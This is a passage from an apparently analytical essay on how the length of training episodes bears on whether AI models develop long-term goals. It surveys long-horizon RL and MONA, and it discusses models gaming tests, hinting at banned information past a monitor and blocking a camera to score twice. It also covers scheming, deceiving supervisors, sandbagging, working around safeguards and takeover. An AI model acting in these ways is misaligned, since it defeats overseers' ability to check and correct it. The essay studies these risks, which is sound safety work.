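| Shorter tasks | A smaller system passes its tests | After a few hours |
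| Subtasks | One module passes its own tests | After each module |
| Judged steps | A judge expects the step to be useful later | After each step |
| Separate components | A planner, programmer or reviewer does its own job well | After each job |
| Predicted outcomes | An assessor expects the system to raise next year's profit | Before anyone knows the profit |

### Generalization from shorter tasks

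The simplest alternative is to train on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) illustrates why it might, with a formula for the chance of completing a task of H steps:

S = p^H

where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. If short training raises p to 99.9%, the agent completes 37% of the 1,000-step tasks without ever having practised one. Like Ord's half-life model, the formula assumes that later steps are no harder than earlier ones.

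In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with tasks that need the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. They also used Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and a web navigation task. According to the research index LabIndex, the main model was the very small Qwen3-1.7B.

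Greater length alone made training unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes two causes. The first is that the model rarely solves a long puzzle, so it has few successes to learn from. A model that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time would solve 12% of puzzles with 20 empty cells and 0.9% of those with 45. With eight attempts at each puzzle, it would solve 65% of the shorter puzzles at least once but only 7% of the longer ones, and the puzzles it never solves would provide no training signal for GRPO. The second is that a failure at step 50 also counts against the 49 steps before it, even if they were all correct.

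Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. They let the model take several actions in one turn, such as filling three cells, and broke the goal into parts, such as completing one three-by-three block. Both made training more stable and improved the results. The models also generalized to longer tasks. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

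Only some of these methods bear on the safety argument. Rewarding single blocks and training on smaller puzzles bring the reward closer to the action. Filling three cells at once reduces the number of decisions, but if the reward still depends on the finished puzzle, the first decision gets credit for consequences just as far away as before.

Sudoku is also a favourable case, because filling the fortieth cell takes the same kind of reasoning as filling the fourth. WisPaper notes that the models had trouble with puzzles that needed a solving technique absent from their training. A month-long project is likely to contain many problems that need unfamiliar techniques.

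*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much weaker transfer with the same small model. After being trained on examples of four-step workflows until it completed all of them, the model completed 25% of eight-step workflows and no 16-step ones. The researchers also tested it on individual steps, giving it a correct record of the earlier ones. On steps after the fourth, it got 68.8% right in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% in the 16-step ones.

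These accuracies are enough to explain the failures. If the first four steps are always right, the formula predicts success on 22% (0.688^4) of eight-step workflows and 0.03% of 16-step ones. Errors compounded, and the later steps also became harder for the model, perhaps because more material had accumulated. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results. METR's typical long task, in which each repair exposes a new problem, is closer to these workflows than to Sudoku.

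#### Lengthening the tasks gradually

Developers can also start with short tasks and make them longer as the model improves. *h1* (2025) tested this on chains of school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. On chains of two problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 35% to 39% after training on single problems, but to 59% after training on chains that grew from one problem to five. On chains of five, training on the growing chains raised accuracy from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training on long chains from the start didn't help, because the model received too little useful feedback.

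*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, 2026) uses a similar schedule, starting with short interactions and extending them in stages. *KLong* (2026) first trains the model on pieces of long attempts, then uses reinforcement learning with increasingly long timeouts. Gradual schedules make long training possible, but the episodes eventually become long, so these methods support the forecast's premise more than they undermine it.

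How long training episodes need to be depends on the task. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents limited to five steps learned quickly but got worse with further training, while agents allowed 20 steps learned slowly but ended up more robust. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a search agent with a limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt. When the researchers halved the limit, many attempts ran out of tokens, the agent came to search less, and the share of attempts with a valid answer fell from 99.9% to 67%.

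Training on attempts that are too long can also do harm. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a limit of 50 steps helped on tasks that involve several apps but made training unstable on another benchmark. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on attempts of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest attempts gave up too early, while those trained on the longest sometimes kept changing a working program until they broke it. On one task, the model trained on the longest attempts succeeded in three of eight tries, compared with five of eight for a model trained on attempts half as long.

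None of these experiments comes near a month of work. They do suggest that training length and task length need not be equal. If a model can handle tasks k times as long as its training tasks, the date when developers need episodes of a given length moves back by

delay = doubling time × log2(k)

Going from 20 or 30 empty cells to 45 is a factor of about two, which would delay long episodes by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the fast rate. A factor of eight would delay them by 11 months. The maths chains and the workflows suggest that k can also be close to one. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* warns against simple rules here, such as the hypothesis that the computing power needed for training grows with task length. It concludes that transfer from other tasks and gradual schedules save too much training for that rule to give good estimates.

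### Rewards for subtasks

A developer who can't rely on generalization could divide the project and reward each part. This works well in Sudoku because a correct block is always part of the correct solution. But a software module can pass its own tests and still be wrong for the finished project, as with the module that stores prices without dates. Everything built on that module passes its tests too. To avoid this, someone has to specify in advance what each module must do for the others, which may be most of the difficulty on a new kind of project. Cotra has made a similar point about dividing work among agents.

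Subtask rewards also don't necessarily shorten the episode. Suppose the billing system has 20 modules, each worth one point. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a decision in the first module still gets credit for all 20 points. If the agent uses the first module to weaken the tests for the other 19, training reinforces that too. The episode shortens only if the developer credits each module's reward to work on that module alone. But then the agent has no incentive to make the first module convenient for the rest, unless the developer rewards that separately.

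### Rewards based on a judge's forecast

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), supplies such a reward. Each step earns

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the step's immediate reward and r_A is approval, a judge's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The update for a step uses only that step's reward. The agent can still learn to prepare for work weeks ahead, but only in ways that the judge considers useful. The judge could be a person, another model or even a research team, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. Shah is the senior author of the paper.

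#### The experiments

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved each programming problem in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. A language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended on the share of tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first step credit for the second step's score.

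Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the code then scores 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA uses only the tests' own score, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't favour easy tests.

The researchers trained ten models with each method. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. These models earned more reward in training than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

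In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Models trained normally learned to hint at nationality through tone. One described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalised such hints. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these models' performance dropped sharply. The MONA models did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change made little difference to their performance.

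The third experiment used a small grid world, which allowed longer episodes. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original researchers' published data and adds a new test.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
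|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect judge | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned judge (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect judge had access to the values of a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced it with a classifier trained on examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. The agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the best run had 1,536 steps and the original experiment had about a million. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how safe a learned judge would be after full training.

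#### Where the method fails

The judge has to be good at forecasting. When Farquhar and colleagues made the judge in the grid world less accurate, the agent needed credit from more of its later steps to do the task well. Giving it that credit also made camera-blocking more likely.

Letting the judge look at outcomes would improve its forecasts but can remove the protection against cheating. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of a model make the decision and checking the result. The agent learned to pass hints about nationality to this copy, and the cheating returned. The paper orders possible judges by how much they rely on outcomes. The safest kind assesses whether the step would help if the judge had to finish the task personally. The kind that relies on outcomes most lets the agent finish and rewards what happened, which is ordinary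 reinforcement learning.

Even a careful judge will miss some good ideas, so a MONA agent would have little chance of learning AlphaGo's surprising move. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers. The paper recommends steps no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately, and says that current systems probably don't need MONA.

The language-model experiments had only two steps each. For month-long research, an AI judge would have to recognise promising ideas early, and in Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 did this only somewhat better than chance.

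### Agents built from separately trained parts

Another option is to put the long-term planning in software around the model, which stores the plan, gives the model one piece of work at a time and saves the results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes work that fits into one context from work that such software carries across many contexts or sessions. The developer can train the model on the pieces alone, so no training update depends on whether a month-long project succeeded.

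Carlsmith gives an ambitious example in which somebody wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI model proposes each next step, aiming only for the person to approve of that step. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, the approved steps together could achieve something that neither the person nor the short-sighted model was planning alone. Carlsmith thinks this is a good deal safer than building an AI with the year-long goal.

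The parts may not work well together. The survey reports that models in long-running agents lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished jobs done and drift from the original goal. Training each part on its own short task gives it little practice in avoiding these failures.

Memory seems to be one part of long tasks that needs longer training episodes. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a model to keep notes for an agent that plays a series of games. Notes are useful only if they help later, so the length of the episode determines which kinds of note earn a reward. Training over five turns led to better results than training over two, and the gap widened as the agent played more games. Five turns is still very short, but the same reasoning suggests that a model that keeps notes for a month-long project would benefit from rewards that arrive much later than its notes.

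Carlsmith raises two further worries about short-sighted components. Someone could easily turn them into a dangerous long-term planner by changing the software around them. Developers who train directly on long projects may also get better results, in which case competition would favour long episodes even though the alternatives work. So the forecast's premise can hold even if long episodes aren't necessary, as long as their advantage outweighs their drawbacks, including how few training rounds fit into a few months.

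### Short episodes aimed at long-term results

A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward. It could instead reward decisions that an assessor expects to raise the profit, as the company in Carlsmith's example does. This resembles MONA's approval, except that the company wants the model to pursue a result that comes after the episode ends.

The model might learn to care only about the assessor's opinion. It would then be an on-episode reward seeker, good at writing plans that look profitable. Or it might learn to care about next year's profit, as the company hoped. The company would then have deliberately created a beyond-episode goal, using episodes that may last only an hour.

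Carlsmith thinks such a model would be at risk of scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. Training would have given it practice at thinking about the distant future, and the length of the episode wouldn't limit how far ahead it thought. For example, an hour-long episode scored by a ten-year forecast rewards thinking ten years ahead.

Forecasts are also less precise than results. An assessor may be able to predict that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will seriously harm other people along the way. A reward based on what happened over those three years could distinguish a model that pursues profit honestly from one that pursues it even if it seriously harms others. A reward based on the forecast may be the same for both, which makes short episodes riskier than long ones in this respect.

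Carlsmith also gives a reason for less concern. If the assessor is accurate and hard to fool, a model that wants the long-term profit can earn the highest reward by pursuing it openly, so it would gain little from gaming its training. The risk is greatest where the assessor is easy to fool or can't tell good long-term goals from bad ones.

MONA may have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on immediate rewards can still act on long-term plans, and that a model with a character of its own might cheat in ways its training never rewarded. Their experiments measured what agents did on the training tasks, but didn't test whether a model that earns approval for thousands of far-sighted steps comes to care about the distant results.

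Developers already use short training episodes to influence how models treat the distant future. Carlsmith's example is harmlessness training, in which a model learns from short conversations to refuse dangerous requests. Its developers want it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. If the training works as intended, the model gives weight to harm a decade away, even though its training conversations lasted only a few minutes.

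## How longer episodes could change what a model aims at

If a developer starts rewarding month-long attempts as a whole, the model will probably get better at month-long work, but the safety argument is about its aims. The model might still care only about reward within the episode, but have far more time to misbehave to get it. Or it might become more likely to care about what happens after the episode ends.

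### What training on a month rewards

Carlsmith considers training in which each update depends on an action's consequences a full month later, so a model that ignores those consequences loses reward. This pushes the model to think a month ahead, but not to care about anything after that. Training penalises a model that gives up reward within the month for something later, just as training on five-minute episodes penalises a model that gives up reward within the five minutes. Carlsmith concludes that this basic argument against beyond-episode goals is equally strong for short and long episodes.

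According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), developers who train language models on automatically checked results typically set the discount factor γ to 1, so in a month-long episode a result on day 30 counts as much as one on day 1. With a γ of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away would keep only 0.004% of its value, so adding weeks to the episode would hardly change what the model learned about its early steps.

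Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result about incentives. They say that an agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acting at step i has this incentive for every state and every reward from then until the final step, T:

s_i, …, s_T and r_i, …, r_T

A longer episode adds to the list of things worth controlling, but nothing after T is ever on it.

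The theorem describes what would bring an agent more reward, which doesn't settle what a trained model will care about. Carlsmith points out that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem might want the problem solved even after the five minutes are up. Training penalises that goal only when the model gives up reward in the episode to pursue it, for example by spending the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century.

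### Schemes that pay off before the deadline

An on-episode reward seeker can become more dangerous without any change in its aim, because a longer episode gives more plans time to earn reward. Carlsmith supposes that a takeover, or seizing control of the process that assigns reward, would take at least six months. A reward seeker whose episode ends sooner gains nothing by joining. If reporting other AI systems earned it reward, it would have a reason to do so when it learned they were planning a takeover. With a year-long episode, the same model could have a reason to take part.

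Long episodes also give such a model more reason to hide what it is doing. If people who discovered its aims would shut it down or modify it, it has to appear harmless until the episode ends. This matters little in a four-hour attempt that nobody looks at until the end. In a month-long attempt, supervisors might check every day, and the model might have to deceive them for weeks. Carlsmith says such deception can closely resemble a schemer's long-range planning.

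One method of detecting reward seekers would then work less well. In what Carlsmith calls an honest test, developers give a model a real opportunity to earn reward by misbehaving and make sure it knows the offer is real. An on-episode reward seeker should accept, whereas a schemer may refuse because it hopes for more power later. But if the offer comes on day 3 of a 30-day episode and accepting it would spoil a better opportunity on day 20, the reward seeker also has a reason to refuse. Developers could avoid this problem by running the test as a separate episode.

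Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, raises a similar problem. Carlsmith expects an on-episode reward seeker to do its best on a task whose result people can check, if that task is the whole episode. But if the task falls in the first week of a month-long project, the model might gain by hiding an ability it plans to use in the fourth week.

### Habits that a longer-term goal could use

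Carlsmith also thinks that training on fairly long episodes makes a model at least somewhat more likely to develop a goal that extends beyond the episode. He is much more confident in some steps of the argument than in others.

| Claim about training on month-long episodes | Carlsmith's confidence |
|---|---|
| It puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything later | Follows from his definition of the incentivized episode |
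| It gives an on-episode reward seeker a reason to join schemes that pay off within the month | Stated without reservation |
| It builds habits of long-range reasoning that make a beyond-episode goal easier to form | Plausible, and his most concrete reason |
| It makes the model think more about matters beyond the episode, to which a goal could attach | "Especially speculative" |
| A model that cares about a month slides into caring about the indefinite future | A "very hazy" intuition that he can't justify |

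The claim about habits depends on how a model's goals relate to the rest of its thinking. If a model stored its goal separately from a general planning ability, training could replace a one-month goal with an endless one without changing anything else, and long-range habits would make no difference. Carlsmith doubts that human minds work this way. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near term. Tiny changes to the connections in the man's brain probably wouldn't make him devoted to the far future, because much more than one goal would have to change.

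Gradient updates change a model in small steps, and on a naive view each step has to improve the reward. A model trained on month-long projects would already have some of the habits that a longer-term goal needs, so fewer steps would be needed to give it such a goal. Carlsmith puts little weight on intuitions about what small changes can't achieve, though, and compares them to the belief that eyes couldn't have evolved.

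The effect of these habits may be modest. Planning far ahead doesn't require caring about what comes after the plan. A chess program can look many moves ahead without having any aim beyond checkmate. Models also learn much about the long term during pretraining, from histories, biographies and business plans. Training on month-long episodes would add practice in acting on that knowledge. But developers couldn't easily remove the habits if they proved dangerous, because month-long work depends on them.

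Longer episodes could also weaken an argument against scheming. A schemer has to work out why it should do well in training, which uses computation it could have spent on the task. In a toy calculation in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), this reasoning takes about 10 of the 10,000 steps of computation available for each input, or 0.1%. Carlsmith notes that the calculation may not apply to a model with a memory, which needn't repeat the reasoning each time.

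Suppose a model writes out the reasoning once, in 1,000 tokens, and then remembers the conclusion. The reasoning would take up 10% of a 10,000-token episode but less than 0.01% of a 33-hour attempt containing 12 million tokens. A schemer would also have to keep checking whether it had a chance to escape and whether that chance was a trap. The share of tokens spent on these checks wouldn't shrink in the same way.

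### Three possible thresholds

The safety argument does not fail at one particular episode length. A forecaster could set the threshold at episodes long enough for the model to interfere with its reward, to benefit from gaining lasting resources, or to start treating the future as unlimited.

#### Interfering with the reward

Models can already interfere with their rewards in very short episodes. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the model needed only one step to write tests that were too easy. Taking over a company's whole reward process would be much harder, and the time required would depend on the company's security and the model's ability. Carlsmith uses six months only as an illustration. One commentator has suggested that a capable model could copy itself onto the internet within 15 minutes and decide what to do next from there.

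Agent speed makes a threshold in calendar time even less certain. An agent working at five times human speed could do nearly two working years of human work in a 30-day episode. A plan that looks far too slow for the episode might therefore fit, unless it has to wait for people or physical processes.

#### Gaining lasting resources

Acquiring money or computing power takes time, so it makes sense only if enough of the episode remains to use them. Suppose that reward is proportional to the work done by the deadline. An agent can spend c hours acquiring resources that then multiply its rate of work by m. In an episode of L hours, this pays if

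m × (L − c) > L, or L > c × m / (m − 1)

If an agent takes 10 hours to acquire resources that double its rate of work, it gets more done overall in any episode longer than 20 hours. If the resources raise the rate by only 20%, the episode has to be longer than 60 hours. An agent with a four-hour episode would ignore both opportunities, while one with a week-long episode would pursue both.

Monitoring can remove the incentive. If the attempt has a probability q of costing the agent all its reward, the condition becomes

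(1 − q) × m × (L − c) > L

If acquiring the resources that double the rate of work carries a 20% chance of losing everything, they are worth acquiring only in episodes longer than about 27 hours. If the chance is 50% or more, they are not worth acquiring in an episode of any length.

Extra resources also have to be useful for the task. Carlsmith contrasts a model that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with one that has to make three to five paperclips by 5 pm today. The second model has little reason to seize resources, unless it becomes obsessed with checking its work. A month-long software project that either passes or fails resembles the second case, while a month of trading for the highest possible profit is closer to the first. The resource threshold could therefore be a day for some kinds of training, and other kinds might not have one.

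#### Treating the future as unlimited

The threshold for generalizing to the indefinite future is the hardest to estimate. Carlsmith considers whether simplicity could explain why a model trained on months-long episodes would drop the time limit on its goals when one trained on minutes-long episodes would not. But he sees no clear sense in which "five minutes" is simpler than "a month".

Another possible explanation is that longer episodes contain a smaller share of decisions where limited and unlimited aims lead to different choices. Suppose a model can invest a coin at any time and get two back ten days later. If at least ten days remain, a model aiming for coins by the end of the episode and a model aiming for coins with no time limit will both invest. With less time left, only the second will.

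| Episode length | Share of the episode in which the aims disagree |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 100% |
| 30 days | 33% |
| 300 days | 3% |

The share falls gradually, so this explanation doesn't provide a threshold either. Training would still penalise the unlimited aim near the end of each episode, and developers could strengthen that pressure by adding more decisions where the aim leads to a penalty. Carlsmith suggests offering a model the chance to give up coins in the current episode for more coins later, then penalising it for accepting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins forever might refuse the trade to stop training from changing its goal.

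It is also unclear what unit of time a model would use. Carlsmith suggests that a model might learn to finish within a certain number of steps or tokens rather than days. If a user then took a week to reply, a goal that fit within every training episode could extend well beyond the length of those episodes. He thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that a language model partly determines the length of its own episode, because the episode ends when the model finishes its response. A model could therefore learn to care about the time until it submits its work, however long that takes.

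A goal about a single episode can give a model reasons to act long after the episode ends. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the number recording its reward to stay unedited in a database. It would have a reason to keep power indefinitely to protect that number, even if it had earned the reward in five minutes. He doesn't count this model as a true on-episode reward seeker, but it is close to one, so relying on short episodes alone is risky.

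### Whether a reward seeker cares about other episodes

A model that wants reward might want it for more than its current attempt. A beyond-episode reward seeker cares about reward for a larger self, such as all the copies of the model that share its weights. Two researchers who compared the possibilities in 2026 gave these tentative odds for models in the near future, assuming that the model is a reward seeker of some kind:

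| Kind of reward seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, and acts to protect its motives from training | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, and does not protect them | 20% |

A model that begins to seek reward might care about more than its current episode because it might think of its other copies as part of itself. Pretraining text usually treats an AI model as a single entity with one name, and companies may reinforce this by training all copies to have the same stable character. The researchers cite a model that others had built to cheat for reward. When someone asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it reasoned about how to weaken the detector, although nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. They call this weak evidence because the model didn't develop its tendency to cheat in ordinary training.

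Training can discourage a model from caring about what happens beyond the current episode when episodes affect each other. In a method called confessions, a model finishes a task and then earns a separate reward for honestly reporting how it did it. A model that wants future copies to keep using a trick might conceal the trick and lose that reward. If episodes are isolated, this pressure is weak or absent, and the wider concern could survive without the model doing anything to protect it.

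A model under this pressure might pretend to care only about the current episode. The researchers doubt that near-future models will do this well. The two kinds of reward seeker are so similar that a small update could turn one into the other, especially if a model's idea of itself is easy to change. A beyond-episode reward seeker would also be constantly tempted to seek reward for other copies during training, so it would often reveal this aim. A model that wanted paperclips would have fewer chances to reveal its aim, because it couldn't make any during training.

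Other considerations favour models that protect their motives. They would try to pass safety tests so that developers release them, while an on-episode reward seeker has no stake in its release. Any competent reward seeker also has to understand how people oversee it, which is much of what it needs to know to deceive them. Wider motives could also spread after release, for instance through notes that one copy leaves for another.

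These reasons mostly concern what a model regards as itself and depend little on episode length. By these odds, then, a reward seeker has a 45% chance of caring about reward beyond its episode, even if episodes stay short. That is a large exception to Shah's expectation that models trained on short episodes will want only short-term reward.

Longer episodes could still make beyond-episode reward seekers more likely. The researchers expect training to favour on-episode reward seekers partly because thinking about other episodes wastes effort, and a fixed amount of wasted thinking matters less in a long attempt. They also note that a beyond-episode reward seeker might care only about the near future, and so have no reason to resist an update that takes effect later. If month-long training episodes made these models care about a longer period, more of them would have a reason to protect their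 motives.

### Persistence in long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks often kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had stopped. Persistence within a task explains this behavior as well as longer-term goals do. OpenAI describes the model as taking unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal, and none of its examples involves the model seeking something for itself after the task. An on-episode reward seeker could behave this way, and so could a model that had learned not to give up.

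Some of the behaviour may have come from poor memory rather than a new goal. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. But forgetting can't explain every case, because the model sometimes stated that it was working around a safeguard.

Other experiments show that training on longer attempts can make a model more persistent without any reward for distant outcomes. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, a model with 8 billion parameters learned by imitating a stronger model's attempts, with no reinforcement learning. As the researchers extended the examples from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts in which the model recovered from a failure rose from 61 to 83. Its successful attempts also took more steps,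 averaging 12.7 with the 16,000-token examples and 10.8 with the 12,000-token ones. By contrast, the web agents in *Thinking vs. Doing* often stopped too early after training on short attempts, even when they had plenty of time left.

Persistence is dangerous on its own, since a model that keeps trying for longer has more chances to find a weakness in its restrictions. But it doesn't give the model goals that extend beyond the task. Persistent cheating within an episode is consistent with the safety argument, so OpenAI's account is only weak evidence against that argument.

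OpenAI also writes that long-running models may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks". This phrase describes how long models can work in use. It doesn't show that OpenAI trains on episodes longer than a week, because an agent can work for longer than any of its training episodes lasted.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of training episodes and then measured concern for later outcomes. The closest is Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, where the agent was more likely to block the camera when it was credited with more of its later steps. A longer rewarded span can therefore lead to longer schemes. But all the agent's gains came within the episode, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have cared about anything afterwards.

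Researchers have also measured how finished language models weigh the present against the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. The choices of larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve better than those of smaller ones. In its simplest form, the curve is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of an amount A after a delay of D days, and a larger k means less patience. Unlike an exponential curve, it flattens out, so distant rewards keep more of their value.

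*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 180 days is worth about $30 now to a typical person and $58 to a model with a k of 0.004.

These preferences weren't stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered the small model Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Given a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet, the model still chose the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time. Its answers depended heavily on the order of the options. The best commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

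Models can therefore express patience on a scale of years, although the published training episodes last hours. The models may be repeating financial advice from their pretraining text, and choosing a hypothetical payment has no consequences for them. Neither study compared models trained on episodes of different lengths, so neither shows whether longer episodes make models more patient.

Researchers could run a more direct experiment by training some copies of a model on one-hour tasks and others on similar thirty-hour tasks. They could then give each copy the button test, in which pressing the button gains one point now but loses ten in the next episode. If the copies trained on longer episodes refused more often, the longer episodes probably led them to give more weight to later outcomes. If every copy pressed the button, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that understood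 the test might press the button to hide a longer-term goal.

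## How training can reward effects beyond the intended episode

The forecast so far assumes that a training episode ends when its developers intend. But an action in one attempt can sometimes raise the reward for a later attempt. If training credits the earlier action for that increase, the incentivized episode is longer than the intended one. For example, forty-two linked four-hour attempts, run one after another, would last a week. Training could therefore stop being myopic before time horizons reach weeks or months.

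### An agent that can take or give

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Its developers call each day an episode. The example is based on an experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), in which giving reduced the current reward by half a point and raised the next reward by one point.

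| Yesterday | Today | Today's reward in Carlsmith's version | Today's reward in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took | Takes | 1 | −0.5 |
| Took | Gives | 0 | −1 |
| Gave | Takes | 11 | 0.5 |
| Gave | Gives | 10 | 0 |

An agent that always gives earns more than one that always takes, but on any single day, taking earns more, whatever happened the day before. If training responds only to rewards within the day, the agent should learn to take.

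#### Policy gradients

The first algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. Its discount factor was set to 0, so each update used only that day's reward, and the agents learned to take. In Carlsmith's version, if an agent gives half the time, gifts from the day before add an average of 5 points to each day's reward, so giving earns 5 on average and taking earns 6. Carlsmith wondered whether unexpectedly high rewards after a gift might strengthen giving anyway. On average they shouldn't, because the agent can't see what it did the day before, so the gift raises the average reward for both choices equally.

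#### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. An action can have the higher average because the agent chose it on better days. Suppose taking adds 1 point the same day and giving adds 10 points the next day. An agent takes for one day and then gives for nine. It earns 0 on the first day of giving and 10 on each of the other eight, an average of 8.9. It then takes for four days and earns 11, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 3.5. Giving now looks better, although on any given day taking earns one more point that day than giving does.

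The agents also chose at random 10% of the time. A random take after a day of giving earns 11 and pulls the average for taking back up, so the two averages can stay close together for a long time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents gave most of the time, typically 80 to 90%, even though the discount factor was 0. This happened only when they started with an invented memory of a bad result from taking and a first day that followed a gift. Without this start, the agents always learned to take. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that failures are common.

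#### Selection among a population

Population-based training runs many agents side by side and, after each interval, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Krueger and colleagues scored each agent on the last day of the interval. An agent that usually gives tends to start that day with a gift from the day before, so selection can favour it even while its own training updates push it towards taking. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more giving.

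Selection favoured giving even when each interval lasted one day, because an agent that gives today probably gave yesterday too. Suppose five agents all give and score 0 under the experiment's payoffs. One switches to taking and scores 0.5, so selection copies it. Once the takers have used up their gifts, they score −0.5, and copies of the givers start to replace them.

### Links between episodes in current training

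Many training setups let models affect later episodes, but that alone doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode. Suppose a coding agent spends 20 minutes on a helper script that stays on disk for later attempts. If the update for the first attempt depends only on that attempt's reward, the later benefits don't strengthen the habit of writing scripts. For them to do so, the later reward has to affect either the update for the first attempt or the choice of which model to keep.

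#### Memory carried between attempts

Some methods create this link on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model up to three attempts at each task. The model kept a record of the earlier attempts and wrote a reflection after each failure. If g1, g2 and g3 are the rewards from the three attempts, the credit for the start of the first attempt is

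G = g1 + 0.6 × g2 + 0.36 × g3

Training can reward a failed attempt at Minesweeper if it reveals something that helps the model win the next one. The model's reflection is also rewarded based on the next attempt. Success rates on three tasks were 11 to 19 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same number of attempts.

*MAGE* (2026) goes further by basing its updates on the reward from the last episode in a series against the same opponent. A model trained this way could earn more reward by losing early games to learn how the opponent plays. Earlier episodes can affect later ones even if the environment resets between them. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets for each attempt, but the model keeps the transcripts of all earlier attempts.

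#### Environments without resets

Developers can also train without ending episodes. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* tested this with a standard robot-learning algorithm. After simple changes to the rewards, the version without episodes performed as well as or better than the episodic one. It had difficulty on one task when the robot's body was no longer reset to a starting position. Without episode endings, only the discount factor limits how long after an action a reward can still be credited to it.

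#### Agents that share a codebase

Suppose ten agents work on the same software in four-hour shifts for a month. If each shift has its own reward and a policy-gradient update uses only that reward, the incentivized episode is four hours. If all the shifts share one reward, given when the software ships, the incentivized episode is a month.

In the first case, an agent's own update doesn't reward it for leaving clear notes for the next shift. But if all ten agents are copies of one model, a developer who compares models by how well their teams do is more likely to keep a model that leaves good notes.

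#### Learning during deployment

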